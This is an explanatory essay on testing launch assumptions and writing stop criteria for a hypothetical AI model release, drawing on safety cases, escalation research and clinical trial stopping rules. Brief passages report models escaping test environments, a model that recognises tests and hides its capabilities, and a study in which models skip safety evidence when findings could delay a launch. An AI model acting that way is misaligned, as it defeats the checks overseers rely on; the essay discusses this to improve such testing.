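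Solving one problem can also create new assumptions. Dewar imagines a manufacturer that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factories, which makes it depend on stable interest rates. When the Model M team required a second person's approval to move the weights, it began to assume that this person would read the request before approving it.

Dewar concedes that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, so he offers cases instead. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to think about a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two such hidden assumptions. That is plausible, but he developed the method and has no comparison with teams that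 only reread their plans.

Identifying a weak assumption does not help if nobody tests it. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees warned top executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI's testing depended on the assumption that its models could not escape, and its own staff had said this assumption was vulnerable.

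### Working backwards from the result

Business-school researchers Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan published a related method called discovery-driven planning in *Harvard Business Review* in 1995. They start with the profit a project needs and work backwards to everything that would have to be true to produce it, whereas a conventional business plan forecasts sales and costs and calculates the profit from them. They then attach each assumption to a milestone, so that the team has to check it before spending more. One of their examples is Euro Disney, whose planners expected guests to stay in its hotels for four days on average. Guests stayed for two, because the park had opened with 15 rides, compared with 45 at Disney World. Disney could have questioned the four-day figure before it built the hotels.

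For Model M, the required result is a probability of disaster below 1%. The premortem added the theft of the weights to the estimate, which raised p to 1.4%. If s is the chance that a criminal group gets past the safeguards, and the other guesses stay as they were, then

p = 0.9 × (50% × s × 20% × 50%) + 0.1 × 5% = 0.045s + 0.005

This is below 1% only if s is below about 11%, and the experts had guessed 20%. Working backwards replaces the vague belief that the safeguards are good with a requirement testers can try to check, which is that the safeguards stop at least eight out of nine serious criminal groups. Establishing that figure with confidence takes many attempts.

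Teams tend to postpone tests like this one. Astro Teller, who runs X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot technologies, compares them to people who want a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. They should train the monkey first, because the pedestal is useless if the training proves impossible. Many build the pedestal first because they know how to do it and it gives them something to show the boss. For Model M, the pedestal includes the prices, the launch page and the customer-support scripts. It also includes some work that looks like safety, such as a usage policy that forbids hacking, which the company can write in an afternoon without learning anything about whether the safeguards work.

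### Which test to run first

Suppose the team has picked three assumptions from its premortem stories and designed a test for each. One assumption is about elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show the most it can do.

| Assumption | Test | Cost in days | Chance of failure | Chance of failure per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards hold | Outside experts split an attack across many accounts | 1 | 30% | 30% |
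| Elicitation was adequate | Testers build better tools and repeat the hacking tests | 10 | 40% | 4% |
| Misuse would be noticed | The company stages an attack on a Saturday night | 3 | 10% | 3.3% |

If any failure ends the project, and the result of one test reveals nothing about the others, the team should run the tests in descending order of probability of failure divided by cost. That is the order in the table. The team always pays for the first test, but it pays for the second only if the first passes, and for the third only if both pass. The expected cost in days is

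1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 3 = 9.26

The reverse order costs

3 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 12.54

Simpler rules take longer than the best order. Starting with the assumption most likely to fail takes 11.86 days, because the team spends ten days on elicitation before trying the one-day attack. Running the shortest tests first takes 9.40 days, which is close to the best order only because of the particular figures used here.

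The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring tests, A and B, each with a chance of failure p and a cost c. Running A first saves the cost of B whenever A fails, an average saving of p_A × c_B. Running B first saves an average of p_B × c_A. So A should go first when p_A × c_B is larger than p_B × c_A, or equivalently when p_A/c_A is larger than p_B/c_B. Swapping neighbours doesn't affect the cost of any other test, so the team can keep swapping until the whole list is in order.

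The order of the tests saves time only if an assumption fails. There is a 38% chance that all three pass, in which case the tests take 14 days in any order. A company with three free teams could run the tests at the same time and finish in ten days.

The rule's two conditions rarely hold exactly. When safeguards fail a test, the company will usually repair them and test again rather than abandon the release. This is another reason to test early, and a fault that would take months to repair may deserve an early test even if its ratio is low. The test results may also be related, as they are for Model M.

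### What a test is worth

The rule sets the order of the tests but doesn't determine whether they are worth running. Suppose the company raises its estimate of p from 1.4% to 2%, to allow for routes to disaster that nobody thought of. Releasing Model M would then lose 100 units on average, so the company would hold it back and gain and lose nothing. First, though, it considers a test that catches 80% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

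Imagine 1,000 companies in exactly this position. In 20 of them, releasing the model would bring about a disaster. The test flags 16 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 harmless models. Of the 886 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or 0.45%. Of the 114 that fail, 16 are dangerous, or 14%. The company should therefore release after a pass and hold back after a fail, which gives

expected value = 0.886 × 100 − 0.004 × 10,000 = 48.6 units

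The test raises the expected value from 0 to about 49 units, so the company should be willing to run it if the expense and the losses from delay total less than that. No test could be worth more than 98 units, the expected value of releasing all the harmless models and none of the dangerous ones.

A model that fails the test is still 86% likely to be harmless, as the launch team will probably point out, but the remaining 14% risk is fourteen times the break-even point.

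The value of the test falls quickly if it misses more of the dangerous cases.

| Dangerous cases caught | Risk of disaster after a pass | Expected value with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11% | 78 units |
| 80% | 0.45% | 49 units |
| 60% | 0.90% | 9 units |
| 50% | 1.12% | 0 units |

If the test misses more than about 45% of dangerous cases, a pass no longer brings the risk below 1%. The company would then hold the model back whatever the result, so the test is worthless. False alarms reduce the test's value less than missed dangers do. Wrongly flagging 20% of safe models instead of 10% lowers it by about 10 units, while catching 70% of dangerous cases instead of 80% lowers it by about 20.

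A test can also be worthless because the company is too confident. If it initially believed that p was 0.05%, a failed test would raise its estimate only to 0.4%, and it would release the model anyway. A team can find this out in advance by asking what it would do after each result. If the answer is always the same, the team should look for a better test or admit that it has already decided.

The weak point in this calculation is the 80%. Nobody has a set of AI models known to cause catastrophes with which to measure a test's detection rate, and a model that recognises the test may hide what it can do. The company can partly check the figure by secretly planting faults in the safeguards of a copy of Model M and counting how many the testers find. If they miss half, the company has little reason to believe that they catch 80% of real faults.

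### What happened when founders learned to test

The best experiments on assumption testing come from entrepreneurship. In the first, published in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues gave the founders of 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible, then followed them for about a year. They also taught a randomly chosen group to work like scientists by setting out a theory of why the business should succeed, deriving hypotheses from it and testing them. The other founders could use the techniques from the sessions however they liked.

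*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three more, in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics and believed that customers wanted their problem solved and did not care about the technology. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and the rest as ordinary products, and the cards advertised as solutions sold much better.

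The scientific training had its clearest effect on whether firms abandoned their projects. About a third of all the firms did so during the study, and the training raised the probability by 9.8 percentage points. Trained founders also stopped 2.7 weeks earlier on average. The first trial alone was too small to establish the effect on abandonment, since its estimate was 3.5 points, which could easily have been chance.

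The evidence on changing course is less stable. The researchers counted a "radical pivot" whenever a firm made a major change to what it offered or to whom. In the first trial, trained founders pivoted more. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making: Large Scale Replication and Extension*, a working-paper version of the larger study, reported that they pivoted less. The published version found no clear effect on the total number of pivots, but training made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. This pattern may well be real, since a founder with a theory has less need to try things at random, but the result has changed twice and needs another replication.

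Trained firms earned about €7,000 more than the others, a large difference when the average firm earned less than €16,000. However, many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successes could have raised the average substantially. The estimated effect was positive in all four trials, but when each was analyzed separately, only the Turin trial showed a clear effect.

Camuffo and colleagues treat abandoning an idea as a good outcome because it frees founders to work on something better. But nobody knows what the abandoned ideas would have earned, so some of those decisions may have been false stops. The trained group earned more even though more of its members quit, which would be surprising if they had been abandoning their best ideas. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists six further trials in cities from Bogotá to Chennai, all of which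 have finished collecting data, so more results should arrive soon.

Like the leaders of an AI company, founders are attached to a plan, have already spent money on it, and don't have to look for evidence against it. But the founders in the three later trials averaged about two and a half years of entrepreneurial experience, and more than 70% of the firms across the trials were in services. Frontier AI companies employ many scientists who already know how to test a hypothesis, so training would probably make less difference there. A more likely obstacle for these companies is that testing an assumption could delay or stop the launch.

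The feedback is also different. A founder can advertise two kinds of memory card and count the sales, and her customers are not trying to deceive her. An AI company is looking for a rare disaster caused by people who will study its safeguards and adapt to them. If a founder skips a test, she mostly wastes her own time and her investors' money, whereas most of the harm from a cyberattack falls on strangers. The trials are good evidence that people who learn to test their assumptions abandon more plans, and sooner. It is much harder to establish whether they would also catch a 2% risk of catastrophe, and that can't be judged from revenue figures.

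### The assumptions under a safety case

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases, which set out such assumptions explicitly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases for safety-critical industries.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could write a safety case for advanced AI. The developer states what it will deploy and where, names the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the weights. It then divides the system into parts and argues that neither the parts nor their interactions are likely to cause any of those outcomes. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability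 of catastrophe, which is a tenth of Model M's break-even point.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy enough not to cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Model M's skill at finding software flaws rules out a claim of inability, so the company has to argue that its control measures will stop criminals from using that skill to cause a catastrophe. That argument depends on the three assumptions in the table of tests.

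The company's first assumption is that elicitation was adequate. It designed the safeguards around what Model M could do in the laboratory. Clymer and colleagues want testers to train a model specifically on the dangerous tasks before concluding that it can't do them, and to justify believing that they are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse it. They expect this justification to be difficult because testers are unlikely to discover the best "scaffolding", the software that users build around a model to make it more capable. If Model M can run an attack that its developers thought would need a human expert, the safeguards may be designed to detect the wrong thing.

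The company also assumes that the safeguards would hold against a skilled and patient attacker, and that it would notice misuse in time to stop it. The last assumption matters most if the other two are wrong, because monitoring would then be the only protection left against an attack on a hospital network.

The team can choose the first test by calculating how much each failure would change p. The original estimate of 1% included two guesses of 20%, one for the safeguards failing and one for Model M supplying what the criminals lacked. If either became a certainty, p would rise to 5%. If the company never noticed misuse and defenders always failed to contain the attack, p would rise only to 2%. The two 20% guesses therefore matter equally, and the team should test the safeguards first because that takes one day, while elicitation takes ten.

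If the safeguards survive the first day, the team should still repeat the attack after the ten days of elicitation work, using whatever the testers have built. In the first attack, the experts used Model M as its developers understood it, but users may later have a more capable version with better tools.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases concern training runs, but much of their content would also suit a release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the safety cases have to cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it in real time. The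 company should also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, which bears directly on elicitation.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Clymer and colleagues had similarly proposed that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as if the AI were on trial. Either report provides the persistent criticism that a premortem lacks. The dissenter could make the report more useful by naming the assumption whose failure would do the most damage, so that the company could test it before arguing about the rest.

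Under the guidelines, a safety case can also become invalid. According to Bu, if OpenAI discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, it should immediately activate a plan to pause all affected training runs. In Dewar's terms, the security hole is a signpost. The company behind Model M could write signposts for each of its three assumptions and watch for them after release.

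### When an AI model decides whether to look

AI companies increasingly hand research and testing to AI agents, so a model may decide whether to run a check. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models play a professional about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. Each model could inspect the available safety evidence or skip it and deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez created 900 scenarios by varying the probability and severity of a problem, the penalty for inspecting the evidence, and how the evidence was presented, then ran each scenario five times.

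When the prompt offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. All four are older than their makers' current best models. The severity of the possible problem made a large difference. For example, o3 inspected 15% of the time when the problem was negligible and 89% when it was serious.

The probability of a problem had little effect on whether the models inspected. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. If every problem caused a failure and inspection always revealed it, inspecting would save an average of 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%. Inspecting deducted 30 points, so a model that followed this arithmetic would never inspect at 10% and always inspect at 70%. Yet the models' written reasons consisted almost entirely of expected-value reasoning.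 When Tafveez raised the probability in cases where Sonnet 4.6 had chosen not to inspect, the model mentioned the change more than 90% of the time but changed its decision only 30% of the time.

Charging points for inspection had a much stronger effect. In a follow-up with 50 selected scenarios, every model inspected every time when inspection was free and created no obligations. A charge of 60 points reduced inspection to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Tafveez also tested whether models, as people sometimes do, avoid evidence that might oblige them to fix something. That duty alone had little effect on most models. But when inspection was free, o3's inspection rate fell from 86% with the duty alone to 40% when a finding could also delay or cancel the launch.

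The models behaved better once they had the evidence. In cases serious enough to require a halt, they halted 88% to 100% of the time. Opus 4.8 looked for evidence most often but halted least often overall, so a company can't assume that a model that is cautious at one stage will be cautious at the other.

The experiment was simpler than real work because each model's prompt included the option to look for evidence and the number of points it would lose by looking. An agent in a company would often have to notice for itself that a test was missing. The results are therefore probably optimistic for models that looked often, though an agent that loses nothing by testing might do better than one that loses 60 points. The company can remove this choice for Model M by requiring the one-day attack on the safeguards before anyone, human or AI, may schedule the launch, and by paying for it from a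 budget that the launch team does not control.

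## Writing stop criteria before the results arrive

A test improves a decision only if someone acts on the result. If bad results on Model M's safeguards arrive shortly before the launch, people will easily find reasons to dismiss them, so the company needs stop criteria that leave little room for argument.

### The parts of a criterion

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who advises companies on decisions, popularised the term "kill criteria" in her 2022 book *Quit*. Good poker players decide in advance when they will leave the table. According to Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals*, a short guide based on the book, they might stop once they have lost a certain amount, played for a certain number of hours, or become tired or emotional. The podcast Coaching for Leaders, in a summary of its interview with Duke, says to include both a state and a date. "If we don't have 1,000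 paying customers by 1 June, we stop" includes a state (1,000 paying customers) and a date (1 June), so nobody will need to argue in June about whether the company has met the target.

This form suits a poker player, who can see her losses, decides alone when to leave, and bears the consequences of her own mistakes. An AI company shares the decision among many people, so the rule has to name someone who will act on it. The company also can't count on noticing a problem. Its accounts routinely record how many customers it has, but people usually find a flaw in the safeguards before release only if they look for it. If the date passes without bad news, the safeguards may be sound, or the testers may not have started.

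Suppose the launch plan for Model M includes this rule: "We will reconsider the release if testing reveals serious weaknesses in the safeguards." The launch team could follow it and still release the model regardless of the test results, by calling any weakness minor or by reconsidering only briefly. A better rule would be "If outside testers get a harmful result past the safeguards in any of 300 attempts by 1 March, we will delay the release."

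That sentence has a measure, a threshold, a date and an action, but also a loophole. If the testers start late, make only 40 attempts by 1 March and fail every time, the rule still allows the release. The fifth premortem story, in which the company launched before the testers had finished, could still come true. A complete criterion has three more parts.

| Part | Criterion for Model M |
|---|---|
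| Measure | Outside testers attack the version that the company plans to release, with its safeguards on. Two independent security experts judge whether a result is harmful. |
| Threshold | One harmful result in 300 attempts |
| Date | 1 March |
| Action | General release waits until the company has repaired the fault and the testers have made 300 new attempts without a harmful result. |
| Person who acts | The head of security, or her deputy if she is away, cancels the launch date the same day. |
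| Unclear result | If the testers have made fewer than 300 attempts, or the two experts disagree, release waits. |
| Changes | The company may loosen the rule only by producing strong new evidence and publishing what it changed. |

The company also has to define an attempt, or the launch team could reach 300 by counting trivial requests. Here an attempt means one complete plan of attack, using as many accounts and messages as the tester wants. If 300 such attempts all fail, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% would succeed. The measure specifies the release version because engineers may adjust the safeguards until the last day, and a result for February's safeguards may not hold for March's.

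The row on unclear results probably matters most. Without it, the launch team benefits from delaying tests, because less testing makes a finding of harm less likely.

A company shouldn't write a stop criterion for every worry, though. Model M has three, two from the premortem's five stories and one from the rule about 300 attempts. If Model M is harmless and each criterion has an independent 10% chance of stopping it by mistake, the chance of a false stop is 27% (1 − 0.9³). With ten criteria, it would be 65%. Product on Purpose's *Kill criteria / Tripwires*, a guide to decision methods, distinguishes a kill criterion, which ends a project, from a tripwire, which starts a review. The company can use tripwires for its lesser worries.

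### How strong is the urge to continue?

Stop criteria are a remedy for escalation of commitment, so their value depends partly on how common escalation is. In the 1976 experiment that started this research, Staw asked 240 undergraduates to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice gave the division they had chosen 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0% if it had done well, according to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993).

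Armstrong and colleagues could not reproduce this pattern. They changed the decision to one about advertising or product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students in total. On average, the students reinvested 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to tell which division was the better investment, so Staw's experiment could not show that putting more money into the failing one was a mistake.

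Later tests of Staw's result have had mixed results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) used Staw's scenario with Polish-speaking participants, who simply invested more in whichever division looked more promising. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and the news came with a financial loss.

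The effect may therefore depend on the circumstances, and an AI company's circumstances are unfavourable. Its executives chose to build the model, have usually defended the project in public, and will lose money if they hold the model back. Białek and colleagues left out the step where Staw's participants explained their first choice, and other researchers have found that making people justify a choice strengthens escalation. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, they concluded that the need to justify oneself was a powerful cause of escalation and that students and working professionals were about equally prone to it. The company should write its criteria before it announces Model M, because the announcement is a public justification.

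### Rules that helped people stop

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation. People who set minimum targets in advance, and agreed to change course if the project missed them, put less money into a failing project than others did. Two other methods also worked: making failure less threatening, and telling people that others would judge how they had made the decision. But Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate the results on accountability in 2021, even though they followed the original materials closely. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no attempt to repeat the result on minimum targets, which is the closest thing to a direct test of kill criteria. Product on Purpose found no controlled study of Duke's version.

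*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), by William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin, reports experiments with senior executives, who are more like the leaders of an AI company. The executives had to decide whether to keep a failing new product on the market, and they showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers then tested five remedies. Giving the executives better information or having them write their own stopping rule at launch did little. The two best remedies were committing the executives at launch to a rule that was already fixed and having a new person make the decision, which worked slightly better, but neither eliminated the bias.

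The two studies had conflicting results on whether people benefit from rules they set themselves. Executives who believe in a product may choose lenient limits or feel entitled to revise the limits they set. Either would be a problem for AI companies, which generally write their own safety rules. The launch team for Model M should therefore not set the threshold. The outside testers could propose it, and someone who had no part in building the model could decide whether the result meets it.

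Some rules make people stop too early. Chip Heath showed in 1995 that people often set a budget for a project and quit when they have spent it, even if the next dollar would bring in more than it costs. A budget is easy to track, but it measures what a project has spent instead of what it can still achieve. For Model M, a spending limit could be dangerous as well as wasteful. If the company caps the cost of safety testing and the money runs out after 150 attempts, testing will end while the launch goes ahead.

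The wording of a rule also matters. In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) gave 183 people in Hamburg a general-knowledge test. Each person chose a strategy, such as answering one question per screen or three, and wrote a justification for it. Some then repeated a resolution to work only with the best strategy. Others added one of two if-then plans. If they received disappointing feedback, they would either switch strategy or think about how the strategy had been going. Everyone then saw a run of results that got better or worse, after which they learned that they had scored rather poorly on the first part of the test and could switch strategy.

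| Plan | Switched when recent results were getting worse | Switched when recent results were improving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| "Only work with the best strategy" | 39% | 36% |
| If feedback is disappointing, switch | 58% | 57% |
| If feedback is disappointing, think | 70% | 35% |

The general resolution made almost no difference. It resembles a company's promise to release a model only if it is safe, which nobody disputes but which doesn't specify what to do on 1 March. Both if-then plans helped when results were getting worse. When results were improving, people who had planned to think mostly kept their strategy, while people who had planned to switch still switched. Neither choice was better, because the feedback was invented and the strategies had no effect on the score. With only about 23 people in each group, the difference between 58% and 70% also means little.

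The plan to think worked less well when people were in a hurry, although it seems more sensible because it takes account of new information. In a second experiment, 48 people in New York imagined choosing a way to commute that kept making them late for work, then rated how likely they were to change it on a scale from 1 to 7. With unlimited time, ratings were about 4.5 for both kinds of plan. When people had 5.5 seconds to answer, those who had planned to switch averaged 6.7 and those who had planned to think averaged 4.1. The week before a launch is more like the hurried version, which is a reason to end the criterion for Model M with "release waits" rather than "the executives will review the release".

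### When people ignore the rule

A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. Liang gave 128 business students the case of a company that had launched a new valve for cars. Some learned that the valve had to reach a market share of at least 25%, while the others had no rule. After two years, the share was 23.75%. Of the students with the rule, 73% voted to continue, compared with 51% of those without it.

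In a second experiment with 129 students, the rule explicitly called for ending the project if its share fell below 10%. The share was 9.5%, yet 60% of the students with the rule voted to continue, compared with 43% of the others. This difference was less certain statistically, but most of the students with the rule had still disregarded it. Liang argues that the threshold had become a target, and that the product seemed close to succeeding because the students compared 9.5% with 10% instead of with the company's original ambitions.

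Bringing in a new decision-maker did not prevent this. Among students in the first experiment who had played no part in launching the valve, 35% voted to continue when there was no rule and 69% when there was one. Changing the decision-maker, the remedy that worked best for Boulding's executives, may therefore be unreliable when a project only just fails.

Model M's threshold could also run into this problem. Although the testers either get a harmful result or they don't, the launch team could argue about what counts as harmful. Perhaps the testers obtained attack code that needed a small correction before it would run, or that worked only against an old version of some software. Under the criterion, two outside experts make that judgement, and the company should give them written examples of harmful and harmless results before testing begins.

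People may also have a social reason to keep going. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports three experiments with 3,888 participants. Observers considered people who escalated their commitment more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. An executive who cancels a launch may look unreliable to investors, even if the decision is correct.

Evidence from companies is more limited. Many manufacturers use stage-gate reviews, in which managers decide at fixed points whether a new product may enter the next stage of development. In principle, they cancel any project that fails a gate's criteria. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, found that managers are especially committed to highly innovative projects and often keep funding them after they have begun to fail. Frontier AI models are among the most innovative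 products. When Kumar Sarangee and colleagues studied product teams in 2014, none of the teams reported using stopping rules to limit escalation, according to Liang. In a study of a working organisation, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) found that separating the first decision from later ones helped only under some conditions.

The Model M figures show how much enforcement matters. The test that caught 80% of dangerous cases was worth about 49 units, provided that the company always obeyed the result. Of 1,000 companies in the same position, 114 would fail the test, 16 of them heading for disaster. Releasing all 114 models would bring 11,400 units of benefit and 160,000 units of loss, which works out at a net loss of 148.6 units for each of the 1,000 companies. So if the company ignores a failed test with probability r,

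expected value = 48.6 − 148.6r

This reaches zero when r is about 33%. A company that talks itself out of one failed result in three gets nothing from the test. If it continued as often as the 60% in Liang's second experiment, it would lose about 41 units on average and would have done better to hold the model back without testing it. (The formula assumes that the company ignores results at random. If it mostly ignored false alarms, it would do better.)

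### What public registration adds

A company can quietly abandon a rule that nobody else has seen. Medical researchers could once do something similar. They might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and hospital visits in a trial of a heart drug, then choose which to present as the main result. Trial registration requires them to declare the main outcome in a public database before they begin.

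In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their trials, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, only 2 (8%) did. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which some of the researchers might have presented as the main outcome if they had not had to register.

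The drop is too large to be chance, but that doesn't prove registration caused it. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, and much else changed between them. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, so new drugs had less room to do better. Earlier researchers may have already found the most effective drugs. Journals also adopted stricter reporting standards around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations, including changes in how many trials used a placebo. Stronger evidence would have required registering some trials at random and leaving the others unregistered.

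The mechanism is still plausible for AI. A company that runs 20 safety tests on Model M can publicise whichever results look best. If the outside testers break through the safeguards, it could emphasise that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests from ordinary users. If the company had published its criterion in January, readers would know in March that it had promised to judge the release by the 300 attempts, and they would notice if that result never appeared.

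Publishing the details of a test might help attackers or let engineers tune the safeguards to pass it. The company could instead publish the rule and keep the attack methods secret. It could also post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the full test plan. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and check that nobody has altered the text. The outside testers should keep a copy of the plan in case the company never releases it.

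A company could still register a threshold so lenient that every model would pass, but outsiders could at least criticise it before the launch.

### Changing a criterion after the results

One objection to fixed criteria is that people learn things after writing them. In February, a competitor might release a model that can do everything Model M can. Or testers might get Model M to produce attack code, then discover that the same code has been on a public website for years. Holding the release because of a rule the company knew was outdated would be a false stop.

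Economists have long debated a version of this problem as "rules versus discretion". In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can get worse results by choosing the best policy at every moment than by following a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams. People expect this, so they build. If the government could bind itself never to provide dams, people would build somewhere else.

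Like the house builders, a launch team may commit early, booking the venue and promising the model to customers, if it expects the executives to waive the criterion once those commitments are made. Cancelling might then be very expensive, but only because everyone had expected the executives not to cancel.

The company can keep most of the benefit of a fixed rule and still use new information if it sets a price for changing the rule. Part of that price is evidence. After a failed test, the chance that releasing Model M would bring about a disaster is 14%, or odds of 16 to 98. The company needs the chance to be below 1%, which means odds of 1 to 99. The new evidence must therefore shift the odds by a factor of

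(16/98) ÷ (1/99) ≈ 16

The company needs evidence that is at least 16 times as likely if the release is harmless as if it is dangerous. A report that customers are getting impatient is equally likely in both cases, so it provides no evidence. Passing the same test again is not enough either, because a harmless model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, a factor of only 4.5. Two passes give a factor of about 20, but only if the tests are independent and the company counts every repeat, including the failures. If both tests overlook the same kind of attack, the second pass adds very little evidence.

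A change in the benefit of release would also have to be large to reverse the decision. Suppose a wave of attacks on hospitals made Model M five times as valuable to defenders, raising B from 100 to 500 units. The break-even probability would rise to 5%, still far below 14%. Discovering that the attack code was already public would be a better reason to reconsider, because the failed test might then have revealed no added danger. The company would still need to check that Model M hadn't made the code easier to find or use.

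Before releasing the model, the company would also have to publish the original criterion, the result that failed it, the new criterion and the reasons for the change. An executive with a weak argument may then prefer to wait, but publishing would do little harm to one with a good argument. The original criterion has to be included because people who see only an executive's determination may well admire it, as Dorison's observers did.

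Before the first attempt, nobody knows the result, so the company can freely correct mistakes in the criterion as long as it publishes both versions. It can also make the rule stricter at any time. But if rules are easy to tighten and hard to loosen, they will tend to get stricter with every scare, and false stops will become more common. The criterion for Model M could include an expiry date, such as six months after 1 March, so that the company has to justify the rule again before applying it to the next model.

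## How clinical trials calculate when to stop

A stop criterion with a single date leaves open what people may do with results that arrive earlier. Medical researchers have had to answer this question because patients can die while the data accumulate. If a drug is clearly saving lives halfway through a trial, it seems cruel to keep giving other patients a placebo, and if it is killing people, nobody should wait for the planned end. But early results swing widely by chance, and the obvious way of checking them produces far more errors than people expect.

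### Why repeated looks mislead

When half the patients in a trial get a drug and the rest get a placebo, one group will usually do slightly better even if the drug does nothing. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. A team that tests once, at the end, therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, or finding an effect that does not exist.

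A team that checks its interim results several times, and stops at the first significant difference, is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real effect. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, published in 1978, lists how often this happens when a drug has no effect.

| Number of looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
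| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If there is no limit on how many times researchers can check the accumulating data, the chance that they will eventually find a significant effect rises to 100%, even when the treatment has no effect.

Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% significance level, would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). Five looks at one trial have only a 14% chance because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

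Simulations give similar figures. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites one in which researchers tested after every 10 observations, at most five times, and got false positives up to 14.3% of the time. The paper also notes that repeated testing raises the chance of detecting a real effect. The mistake is therefore to apply the 5% standard afresh at every test, and a team can test as often as it likes if it demands stronger evidence each time.

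Abraham Wald published an early solution in 1945, in which testing continues until the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, but *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that it never caught on in medicine because a trial could go on indefinitely if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses. Peter Armitage later designed trials with stricter significance levels and a test after every pair of patients. That was impractical for most hospitals, so Stuart Pocock proposed a group sequential design, which tests after larger groups of patients, at equal intervals.

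### Three boundaries

Each method sets a stopping boundary for a number called the test statistic, or z. It measures how large the difference between the groups is compared with the differences that chance usually produces:

z = difference between the groups ÷ standard error

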